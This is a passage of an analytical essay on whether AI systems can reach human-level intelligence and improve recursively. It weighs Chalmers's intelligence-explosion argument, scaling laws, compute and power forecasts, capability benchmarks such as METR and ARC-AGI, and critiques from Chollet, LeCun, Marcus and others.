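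The Turing example shows that small advantages can matter a great deal, but it doesn't establish proportionality. That requires a better designer to produce a proportionately more intelligent system, which no human designer has yet clearly done. Turing's computer was important, but it was not more intelligent than he was. Turing also had training and colleagues that the average person did not, so his results don't isolate the effect of intelligence.

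By contrast, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, calls it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess. If intelligence $I$ improves at a rate proportional to $\log I$, a machine with an intelligence of 10,000 improves only four times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10. After a time $T$, intelligence grows roughly like $T \log T$, barely faster than a straight line. That would rule out an explosion, but intelligence would still grow without limit, closing any finite gap to human level if people kept the process going for long enough. The author bases this opinion on a background in complexity theory, which studies how much more of a goal extra computing can achieve, and concedes that nobody can know for sure.

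McDermott objects more directly that the sequence will reach a limit if every increase is exponentially smaller than the one before. His mathematics is right, as the 1.21 example shows. Chalmers answers that McDermott has overlooked the definition of the sequence, which requires each gain to be at least $\delta$. This is a fair defence of the argument's logic, but it gives no reason to think that real machines will keep meeting the definition. McDermott can restate his point as a denial of the second premise.

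McDermott's other objection is that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that the amplification premise doesn't depend on extending one method, since he expects more intelligent systems to think of new and better methods as they go. That is reasonable, but new methods may not arrive on schedule. According to *Introduction*, Awret's (2012) overview of the 2012 symposium, McDermott thinks breakthroughs in hardware design are discontinuous and unpredictable. A loop that depends on such breakthroughs could stall for years between them.

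Even if the algorithms stopped improving, Chalmers thinks greater speed and numbers could make up for it. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. It would be no cleverer than they were, but in practice it might be hard to distinguish from a being that was.

### The superteacher

A parody of Good's argument imagines a superteacher who would train still better teachers. It lets us test the proportionality thesis on teaching, which we know well. Almost nobody expects a teaching explosion, so the parody must have a flaw, and Good's argument might share it.

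Chalmers suspects that proportionality is one of the argument's weak points. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better. Even if teaching worked that way in ordinary cases, returns would probably diminish in extraordinary ones because of the limits of the pupils' brains. He adds that a defender of the argument can claim that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects.

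How much an AI building its successor differs from a teacher depends on what the AI is allowed to change. A teacher must work with whatever brain the pupil has. An AI that only writes training material for a network of fixed size is very like a teacher, and we should expect it to run into similar limits. But if it can replace the network or find a better learning algorithm, it can also change its successor's capacity to learn.

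### Understanding, bodies and culture

Several contributors to the symposium thought the argument left out something human intelligence depends on. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield emphasised understanding, Heylighen the body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. In Awret's summary, Greenfield holds that the brain does not work by computation and that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and wisdom.

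Chalmers replies that his argument never equated intelligence with information processing. Anyone who thinks intelligence is a matter of understanding can substitute "understanding" for "intelligence" in the argument. In that version, people create AI with human-level understanding and then extend it, and the extended systems create systems with still greater understanding.

The argument remains valid after the substitution, but a different claim now needs support. Programming ability could plausibly amplify itself, because programmers write programs and an AI system is a program. It is much less obvious that a person with deep understanding can build something with deeper understanding, since many wise people don't know how they became wise.

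As an alternative to giving the system a robot body, Chalmers suggests simulating the physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain. Heylighen also worried that a system without values would lack something it needs to keep improving, so the supposed intelligence explosion would slow to a halt. Chalmers replies that Heylighen's only reason for expecting a system to lack values is that values require a rich environment, which designers can provide. He admits that simulating an environment may take more resources than simulating a brain alone. If each generation also had to learn by handling physical objects or living among people, faster processors would do little to shorten the time each generation takes. The need for a body and a culture is therefore a stronger objection to the speed of amplification than to its possibility.

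### Chollet on situated intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, gave the best-known version of this objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In the passages that MIRI quotes, he argues that intelligence is always specific to a body, an environment, a culture and a set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive beyond a few days. He also argues that tuning an agent's brain is not enough to make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt is not enough to raise a factory's output. On this view, civilisation as a whole builds AI, and a single superhuman machine could not build its successor alone, any more than a single human could.

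Yudkowsky's reply is that generality comes in degrees. Imagine a rule that always gives a coin a 73% chance of landing heads. It is perfect for one kind of coin and poor for the others. Laplace's rule, which after $M$ heads and $N$ tails gives a probability of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

for another head, can learn the bias of any coin. A person can also notice that heads and tails are alternating, which Laplace's rule cannot. All three depend on the world having some regularity, but it would be odd to conclude that none is more general than another.

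He also asks why Chollet's reasoning would not equally show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, who also have bodies and environments. This is a strong reply to the claim that surroundings severely limit intelligence. However, it does not support proportionality, because chimpanzees did not design humans.

Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence that one system can outdo a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. The program surpassed all human play at Go after three days of playing against itself, and he sees no sharp distinction between learning Go and learning to reason or do science. At least one important difference is that the rules of Go determine who won, so the program could score its own games. A research system has to find out whether a new design is better, and for the abilities that are hardest to test, that may take longer than inventing the design.

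Chollet's other main argument is that recursive self-improvement is already common and doesn't explode. Better robots make better robots, and money makes more money, but as one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks. He also imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, and guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster, which would still be an enormous acceleration. Neither man had data on how faster or better researchers affect AI research.

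Chollet (2012) tried to model the slowdown in *The Singularity is not coming*. He imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with the same amount of effort to spend, and make the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that this effort allows. Averaged over 100 simulations, the first researcher contributed 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246.

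Chollet then considered a self-improving AI facing the same problem. The more it has discovered, the faster it works, but each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor. Its total knowledge approaches a ceiling, so its speed levels off while the value of the next discovery keeps falling, and progress slows toward zero. It can make steady progress only if somebody supplies exponentially growing resources.

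The argument depends on a constant factor, but Chollet's simulation doesn't produce one. The figure fell from 801 for the first researcher to 310 for the second. The same factor would have given the third researcher 120, but the third managed 246. Progress must still end eventually if the stock of discoveries is finite, but Chollet assumed that it is. He argued separately that new fields also become harder to open, and acknowledged that he had not gathered any data to test the model. He also allowed that progress could be exponential at first if there were many large discoveries to make. That early progress might be enough for a system to reach human level.

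In a later, undated interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he calls self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but again says that bottlenecks usually prevent an explosion. His more recent doubts are about extending existing systems. In an invited talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) claims that large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalisation. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that the field is moving towards systems that can adapt to new problems and work out solutions independently. Such systems, if researchers can build them, may be much better than a larger text predictor at the unfamiliar problems involved in designing a successor.

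## Can more computing power, data and training take today's systems to human level?

People who think so mostly argue by extrapolation:

1. AI systems have become more capable, in a predictable way, as developers have trained them with more effective compute.
2. Developers can keep increasing effective compute for several more years.
3. The extra effective compute will be enough to reach human level.

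Past results strongly support the first premise, and the second depends mostly on chips, power stations and money. The third is the hardest to support, because nobody has established where human level falls on the scales researchers use to plot the trend.

### Betting on general methods

The argument rests partly on the history of AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, claims in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit growing computing power have far outperformed methods built on human knowledge. Researchers keep building in what they know about a problem, which helps at first and then stops helping, while computing gets cheaper and others succeed with search or learning. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Sutton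 sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's examples are good evidence about which kind of method to favor, but not about how far any one method will go, because each example compares two approaches to a single task. His essay also applies less clearly to language models than people often assume. He wants agents that can discover things as we do, rather than agents that contain what we have discovered, and a network trained on human text is at least partly the latter.

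In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano coined the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought there was a reasonable chance, above 10%, that people would build one. He did not yet have a measured trend to extrapolate, but learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had done surprisingly well, and he knew of no convincing argument that prosaic AGI was impossible. He argued that safety researchers should therefore prepare for it.

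### The scaling laws

The curve came four years later. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured their average prediction error on new text, usually called the loss. When neither model size nor data held training back, the loss fell as a power of the computing power $C$:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

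A formula like this, fitted to a set of training runs, is called a scaling law. Using ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes about a million times ($2^{20}$) the computing power. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as network depth made little difference.

The curve has to flatten eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at about a trillion parameters, where the loss predicted from computing power fell below what the data could support. They expected the laws to fail by then, and suggested that models might already have extracted all the reliable information in text. They warned that their estimate of this point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. By Epoch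 AI's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with roughly ten to fifty times the computing power at which the contradiction appeared, and GPT-4 was much better than its predecessors.

At least part of the contradiction came from a mistake about data. Kaplan's team had recommended spending most of any extra computing power on larger models and relatively little on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's team had used the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. To test their result, Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla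 beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

They also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The first term is the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The second is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, so

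$$L \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. Raising both $N$ and $D$ tenfold therefore costs about 100 times as much computing power, and gives

$$L \approx 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 \approx 1.81.$$

The fitted numbers were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original optimisation program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the results too coarsely. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 experiments. The corrected formula agrees better with the main recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter, but has a higher floor of 1.82.

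| Computing power, relative to Chinchilla | Loss, original fit | Loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 1.83 |

Under either fit, each hundredfold increase roughly halves the error that training can remove. The lower rows extend the formula far beyond the experiments, so they show only what the formula implies.

### What a lower loss can't tell us

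A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from about 14% to about 16%. It's hard to know whether this reflects a large improvement in ability, because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with reasoning.

Imagine a text of 1,000 tokens in which only ten depend on following a difficult argument. One model gives each of those ten a probability of 10%, and a better one gives each 90%. The second model can apparently follow the argument and the first can't, yet the average loss differs by only

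$$\frac{10 \times \ln 9}{1000} \approx 0.022.$$

A model could achieve the same reduction by getting slightly better at punctuation and common phrases. Kaplan and colleagues compare the problem to economic growth, where one cannot tell from the smooth total which technologies produced it.

The link is even weaker for tasks with many steps. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in 90%. A small, smooth improvement can therefore look like a new ability that appeared suddenly, or it can produce no visible change on a task where the system still fails at almost every step.

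Forecasters have badly misjudged how quickly AI systems would improve. Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay from 2024, gives the example of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of them, and the researchers who published the set thought that relying on larger models alone would be impractical and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. Within a year the best models solved half, and by 2024 they solved over 90%. The essay presents this as a defeat for sceptics, but some of the gain came from letting models reason step by step, so the researchers were partly right about needing new methods. They mainly underestimated how easy those methods would be to find.

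### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In that essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated from these trends and concluded that models might well be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He estimated that effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from GPT-2 in 2019, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4 in 2023, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He expected about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and therefore another jump in ability of similar size. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps, for example by letting a model reason before it answers.

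A later essay in the Situational Awareness series, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, made forecasts that people can now check. It measured clusters in H100s, the leading AI chip at the time.

| Forecast made in 2024 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Largest cluster around 2024: about 100,000 H100s, drawing 100 megawatts | About 100,000 H100s, drawing 150 megawatts |
| Largest cluster around 2026: equivalent to about a million H100s, drawing a gigawatt | About 400,000 newer chips with ten times the 2024 cluster's computing power, drawing 900 megawatts |
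| World AI investment around 2026: about $500 billion a year | The five largest US technology firms alone may spend about $760 billion on capital projects of all kinds |
| AI able to do an AI researcher's work by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports $380 billion of capital spending in 2025 and a forecast of roughly double that in 2026. Not all of this spending is for AI, but the forecast did not overestimate the total.

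Revenue has also roughly followed his trend. He noted that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $2 billion in February 2024 and was doubling about every six months, which would give $64 billion in August 2026. Press reports put the figure above $40 billion in August and near $70 billion in late September, though the later number came from unnamed sources. He also suggested that a company the size of Google or Microsoft might reach $100 billion of AI revenue by mid-2026, which was probably too optimistic.

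Aschenbrenner predicted the inputs well. He also saw that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to check their own work and reason at length, a few months before OpenAI released a model that did. His forecast of human-level research ability is less well supported, because it relies on comparing AI with schoolchildren, a comparison he admitted was "highly imperfect". Even if five factors of ten took AI from preschooler to high-school student, it isn't clear what the next jump "of the same size" would be. A high-school student may become a good researcher after another decade of study, but that student can already do many ordinary things that GPT-4 could not.

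### Measuring capability directly

Researchers now try to track capability without going through the loss. The difficulty is that each benchmark, or standard test, covers a narrow range. Early models all score near zero, later models all score near 100%, and the test is informative only in between. Genewein and colleagues regard "benchmark stitching", which joins many tests into one scale, as a sound basis for extrapolation. Epoch AI, the research organisation that carried out the Chinchilla replication, uses this approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $a_b$, and fits

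$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both.

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's recent estimate of the trend is 14 points a year. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, each tenfold increase has lately brought roughly 14 points. That supports the first premise of the argument but does little to support the third, because no score on the index represents an average human and the index covers only abilities that someone has made a test for.

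METR's time horizons are easier to interpret. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), that length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months over the whole period since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Other groups' estimates of the doubling time, from the first half of 2026, are closer to four months.

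METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the best models have now reached that limit. It put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Reaching a working month of 160 hours would take only 3.3 more doublings, or about 13 months at the four-month rate, but there are no good measurements between 16 and 160 hours.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most jobs. METR's original study in 2025 found that the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth of the horizon for 50%, so a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only about three hours at 80%. METR fits a smooth curve to success rates, and if the curve kept its shape, 99% reliability would require tasks of under five minutes. This is a crude estimate, because a curve fitted mainly to middling success rates is a poor guide to rare failures. But rare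 failures matter to someone hiring an accountant, and an average person is much more than 50% reliable at most of their job. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling about every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute found it was doing, models would reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about ten months after reaching 50%, because a fivefold increase takes 2.3 doublings.

Being able to complete long, well-defined software tasks doesn't make a system human level. These tasks come with instructions and a clear test of success, whereas a new employee often has to work out what the task is.

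### From text to practice

For the first few years, developers extended their systems mainly by pretraining larger models on more text. They could not keep doing that with text from the internet alone. Epoch AI has studied whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until they reach about $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations around 2030. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would train a model with 50 trillion parameters on about $10^{15}$ tokens. According to Situational Awareness, Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, contains a little over $10^{14}$ tokens, or about $3 \times 10^{13}$ after simple removal of duplicates. Training repeatedly on the same text helps, but the benefit vanishes after about 16 passes, which would supply less than half of the tokens the run needs.

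*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 minimises the loss for a given training budget, but that developers who want a model that is cheap to run train a smaller one on far more text. Developers often do this, which makes the shortage of text worse.

Developers have responded by putting more effort into reinforcement learning and into having models reason longer before they answer. A model that attempts problems and learns from the results creates its own training data, so the data doesn't run out in the same way. There was already evidence that work after pretraining could matter a great deal. Aschenbrenner reports that in METR's early agent tests, the success rate rose from 5% for GPT-4's bare pretrained model to nearly 40% after developers improved its later training, tools and surrounding software.

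Ord argues that these newer forms of extension take a lot of computation. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he examined charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using about 100 times as much computation per answer raised its score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%. By his reading, the same rise through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training. One reason is that rewards carry little information, as Turing noticed. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and learns only whether the final answer was right, it receives at most one bit from the whole attempt, while pretraining gives it something to learn from at every token.

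Early gains from reinforcement learning may therefore be a misleading guide to how much computing power later gains will require. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of computing power and reinforcement learning uses 0.1. Because reinforcement learning starts so small, multiplying it by 100 raises the total only from about 100 to 110. Another hundredfold increase raises the total to 1,100.

More reasoning per answer has a different drawback, since users pay for it every time. But prices are falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped five- to tenfold a year, and another that it has dropped thirteenfold a year on average. At tenfold a year, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. This is a good reply to the worry that human-level AI would remain too expensive to use. It is a weaker reply to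 Ord's main point, because prices fall for scores that models have already reached, while the first system to reach a new level still has to be run at full price. Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Under Chalmers's definition, one very expensive system would be enough to count as human-level AI. The forecasters' stricter standard caps the running cost at five times that of human labour, so Ord's objection matters more under that standard.

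### How fast are algorithms improving?

Disagreement about how fast algorithms improve matters as much as disagreement about chips. Genewein and colleagues' estimate of threefold improvement a year matches a long record in image recognition, but they also cite a more recent estimate of about sixfold a year for modern AI models. Over five years, the first rate compounds to a factor of 243 and the second to 7,776. If two forecasters agree about hardware but use different rates, their forecasts of effective compute could therefore differ about thirtyfold.

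Part of the disagreement comes from what people measure. Aschenbrenner points out that the cost of running a model that scores about 50% on the MATH problems fell nearly a thousandfold in under two years, but notes that savings in running a model may not carry over to training one. Prices also fall because of competition and better chips. Some gains can happen only once. Aschenbrenner counts the Chinchilla result as at least a threefold gain in efficiency, but developers can't repeat that gain after they stop making models too large for their data.

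Another problem with treating efficiency as a substitute for computing power is that researchers measure it by how little computing power a new method needs to match an old result. A method that matches last year's model with a third of the computing power does not necessarily produce a better model when developers use the full amount. An increase in effective compute, the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, could therefore bring less new capability than the figure suggests.

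### Chips, power and money until 2030

A training run of $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations, which would use roughly 7,500 to 37,500 times as much computing power as GPT-4, seems physically possible. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* finds that a unified American national project could bring it forward to the end of 2027, for a smaller annual share of national income than NASA received during the Apollo programme. It is less certain that companies will manage it on the ordinary schedule.

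Chips look like a serious but manageable limit. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that AI used less than 10% of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. If the trend he projected continued, AI would need about all of TSMC's 2024 capacity for such chips by 2028 and four times as much by 2030. TSMC had roughly doubled its capacity in the previous five years, so it would have to build factories much faster. He thought specialized memory and the packaging that connects it to the processors would run short sooner.

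Aschenbrenner considered power the tightest constraint. His trend requires a 10-gigawatt cluster around 2028 and a 100-gigawatt cluster around 2030, and the second would use more than a fifth of American electricity production. He argued that natural gas could power the larger cluster, with about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants. Companies have since turned to gas on a large scale. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his predictions, reports that Meta ordered ten gas plants for a site planned at 7.5 gigawatts. The industry analyst SemiAnalysis, in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, estimates that Microsoft has contracted for more than 10 gigawatts.

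However, Microsoft's total covers many contracts, while Aschenbrenner was forecasting a single cluster. Announced plans make sites of about 2 gigawatts more likely in 2028, with 5-gigawatt sites following between 2029 and 2031. If so, his forecasts will start to fail after 2026, when continuing the trend would first require power that nobody has arranged. The shift to reinforcement learning makes this slightly less of a problem, because separate sites can share that kind of training without very fast connections.

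Money may run out before electricity does. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment grows much faster than computing power per dollar, so most of the growth in physical computing power comes from spending more. Sutton's lesson relied on computing becoming cheaper, which could continue for a long time, but spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. If the five largest technology firms doubled their capital spending every year after 2026, they would spend about $12 trillion in 2030. Aschenbrenner's trend reaches $8 trillion of AI investment worldwide that year, which by his conversion is about 24% of American national income. He cites the British railway boom of the 1840s as a precedent, but railway investment averaged only about 4% of national income a year.

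Wachter and Wachter warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with the spending. Aschenbrenner argues in effect that the profits will come, because employers pay white-collar workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI that automated even a fraction of that work would earn enough to cover the spending. That may be true of human-level AI, but investors have to pay for the later steps before it exists, so the funding depends on how much systems below human level can earn.

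## Do today's methods lack something that human-level intelligence needs?

More computing power is worth paying for only if the systems it trains keep getting closer to human level. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought AI researchers were taking such progress for granted, and he called this mistake the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI for decades, adopted the term and defined it as the belief that AI research has been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

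One argument is that a method can keep improving and still never reach a particular goal, as propeller aeroplanes kept improving without ever becoming supersonic. Extending today's AI systems might likewise improve them without bringing them to human level.

Mitchell, a computer scientist, lists systems that people hailed as first steps, including the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3. Nobody built a more general system by extending Deep Blue or Watson. GPT-3 did lead to more general systems, although it isn't yet clear whether they will lead to human-level AI. The fallacy is therefore a good warning against assuming that an early success is a first step, but we can't use it to identify which early successes will lead to more general systems.

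Critics of AI have a mixed record too. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. By 2024 Google DeepMind had built a robot that beat amateurs at the game.

Mitchell argues that neural networks learn shortcuts, which are statistical associations that produce the right answer for the wrong reason and fail when circumstances change. In 2021 she left open whether larger networks and more data would fix this or whether something more fundamental was missing.

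Evidence could settle whether today's methods lack something that human-level intelligence needs, if critics name what they think is missing, explain why larger models won't acquire it, and propose a test that isolates it. If they are right, scores on that test should stay flat while models grow and their other scores rise. Otherwise, scores on the test should rise too, even on problems that developers could not have prepared for.

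### Learning after deployment

A language model's parameters stop changing when its developers finish training it. The model can use whatever is in its current input, but it keeps nothing from one task to the next unless somebody saves notes for it. In a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave this as his main reason for doubting that human-level AI was close. New employees may be nearly useless on their first day and valuable six months later, because they learn from their mistakes and pick up how the firm works. Patel compares training a model on the job to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written instructions about what went wrong, which would never teach anyone to play, however good the instructions were.

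Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* many people cite in favour of scaling, made a more basic complaint in a 2025 interview with Patel. He said that language models learn to imitate what people say and have no goal in the world, so they can't learn from what happens next whether they were right. He wants agents that learn from the results of their own actions for as long as they run. Reinforcement learning already gives models goals and feedback during training, so his complaint fits pretraining better than it fits the systems now on sale, though it still applies to them after training, when that reinforcement learning stops.

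An obvious test is to give a system a job for six months and compare its improvement with a new employee's. Short tasks can't replace this test, because good notes may be enough for an afternoon's work but not for six months of it.

### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 and is building an alternative to large language models at his own company, AMI Labs. In a Paris lecture in September 2026, reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said that these models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. He had been milder in June, when he said that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

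In a BBC interview relayed in DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*, LeCun stood a pen on its tip to illustrate what he thinks today's methods lack. A small child knows that the pen will fall when he lets go, but nobody can say in which direction. LeCun argues that a language model would commit to a single prediction, which would probably be wrong. His own design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), discards unpredictable details and predicts only the rest, here that the pen will fall. A system that could predict the effects of its own actions in this way could compare their likely results and choose the best action.

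The example doesn't quite fit language models, which can spread their probability over all the directions. It fits video better, because a model can list every token with its probability but can't list every possible next image, so it has to leave something out.

LeCun's example of a task beyond today's models is training a robot to do household chores. He says no robot yet understands the physical world as well as a rat does. But human-level AI only has to match people at cognitive work, so LeCun also needs to show that planning or accounting depends on understanding the physical world. He grants that today's models are very good at programming and mathematics, but says they can solve only well-defined, predictable problems.

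### Rules that hold in every case

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks don't reliably learn general rules. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. A person would notice that the answer is always the number itself. The network learned to always output 0 as the last digit, so it got odd numbers wrong. Marcus thinks AI also needs symbols, meaning explicit variables and operations that work for any value of those variables, as in algebra.

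In 2025 he pointed to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The models solved it with a few discs but failed almost completely with more, even when the researchers gave them the procedure. The puzzle takes $2^n - 1$ moves with $n$ discs, so ten discs take 1,023, and a model that averaged one error per thousand moves would fail most attempts. Most people would also make mistakes over that many moves, though an ordinary computer program would not.

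Reliability remains a weakness outside puzzles. On a test of factual recall that penalises invented answers, the best model scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

Defenders reply that a model can write and run a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs. Marcus thinks this vindicates him, because the program is made of symbols. Both sides can therefore claim the same success, which makes it hard to say what would prove either wrong.

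### Unfamiliar problems and few examples

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in late 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He imagined one student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best in the world, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. He expected present methods to keep improving but still fall short. One could test his claim by giving a model problems from a field it wasn't trained on and measuring how much of its skill carries over.

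Chollet's objection is about how much experience a system needs to learn. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that measure, a system that needs a million examples to learn what a person learns from three is less intelligent, even if it ends up equally good. His opinion of language models has shifted. In a 2024 podcast, he called them a dead end on the way to AGI (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). By January 2026, he and his colleagues ranked the arrival of reasoning models with that of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

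They still thought AGI needed new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. In their view, current systems reason well only when their training covers the subject and a verifier can check the answers, while people can reason about subjects they know little about. Chollet has done more than most critics to turn his objection into a test.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet published the first version of that test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In every pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by dropping the objects as if gravity pulled them or by deleting all but the largest shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it correctly to a new grid within two attempts. The tasks need no language, and the only knowledge they need is what most children have by the age of four, such as what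 an object is.

Two features were meant to make the test hard to solve by scaling. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old tasks doesn't help, and three examples are too few for the statistical learning that large networks do well. For some years this worked. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models that answer without reasoning first still do poorly on version 1, despite years of growth. The winner of a 2020 contest reached about 20% by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Scores rose sharply in 2024, when contestants began training their models further on the examples in each task and OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoned at length before answering.

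Version 2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in each task. A task takes people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds on version 1. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. It scored 54%, at about 38 times the cost, when software from the company Poetiq made it check and revise its answers. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

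These scores are weaker evidence of general ability than Chollet intended. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's numbering of colours, in which 3 means green, although nobody had told it the numbering. The foundation concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones. High scores can then come from practice rather than from adapting to unfamiliar problems.

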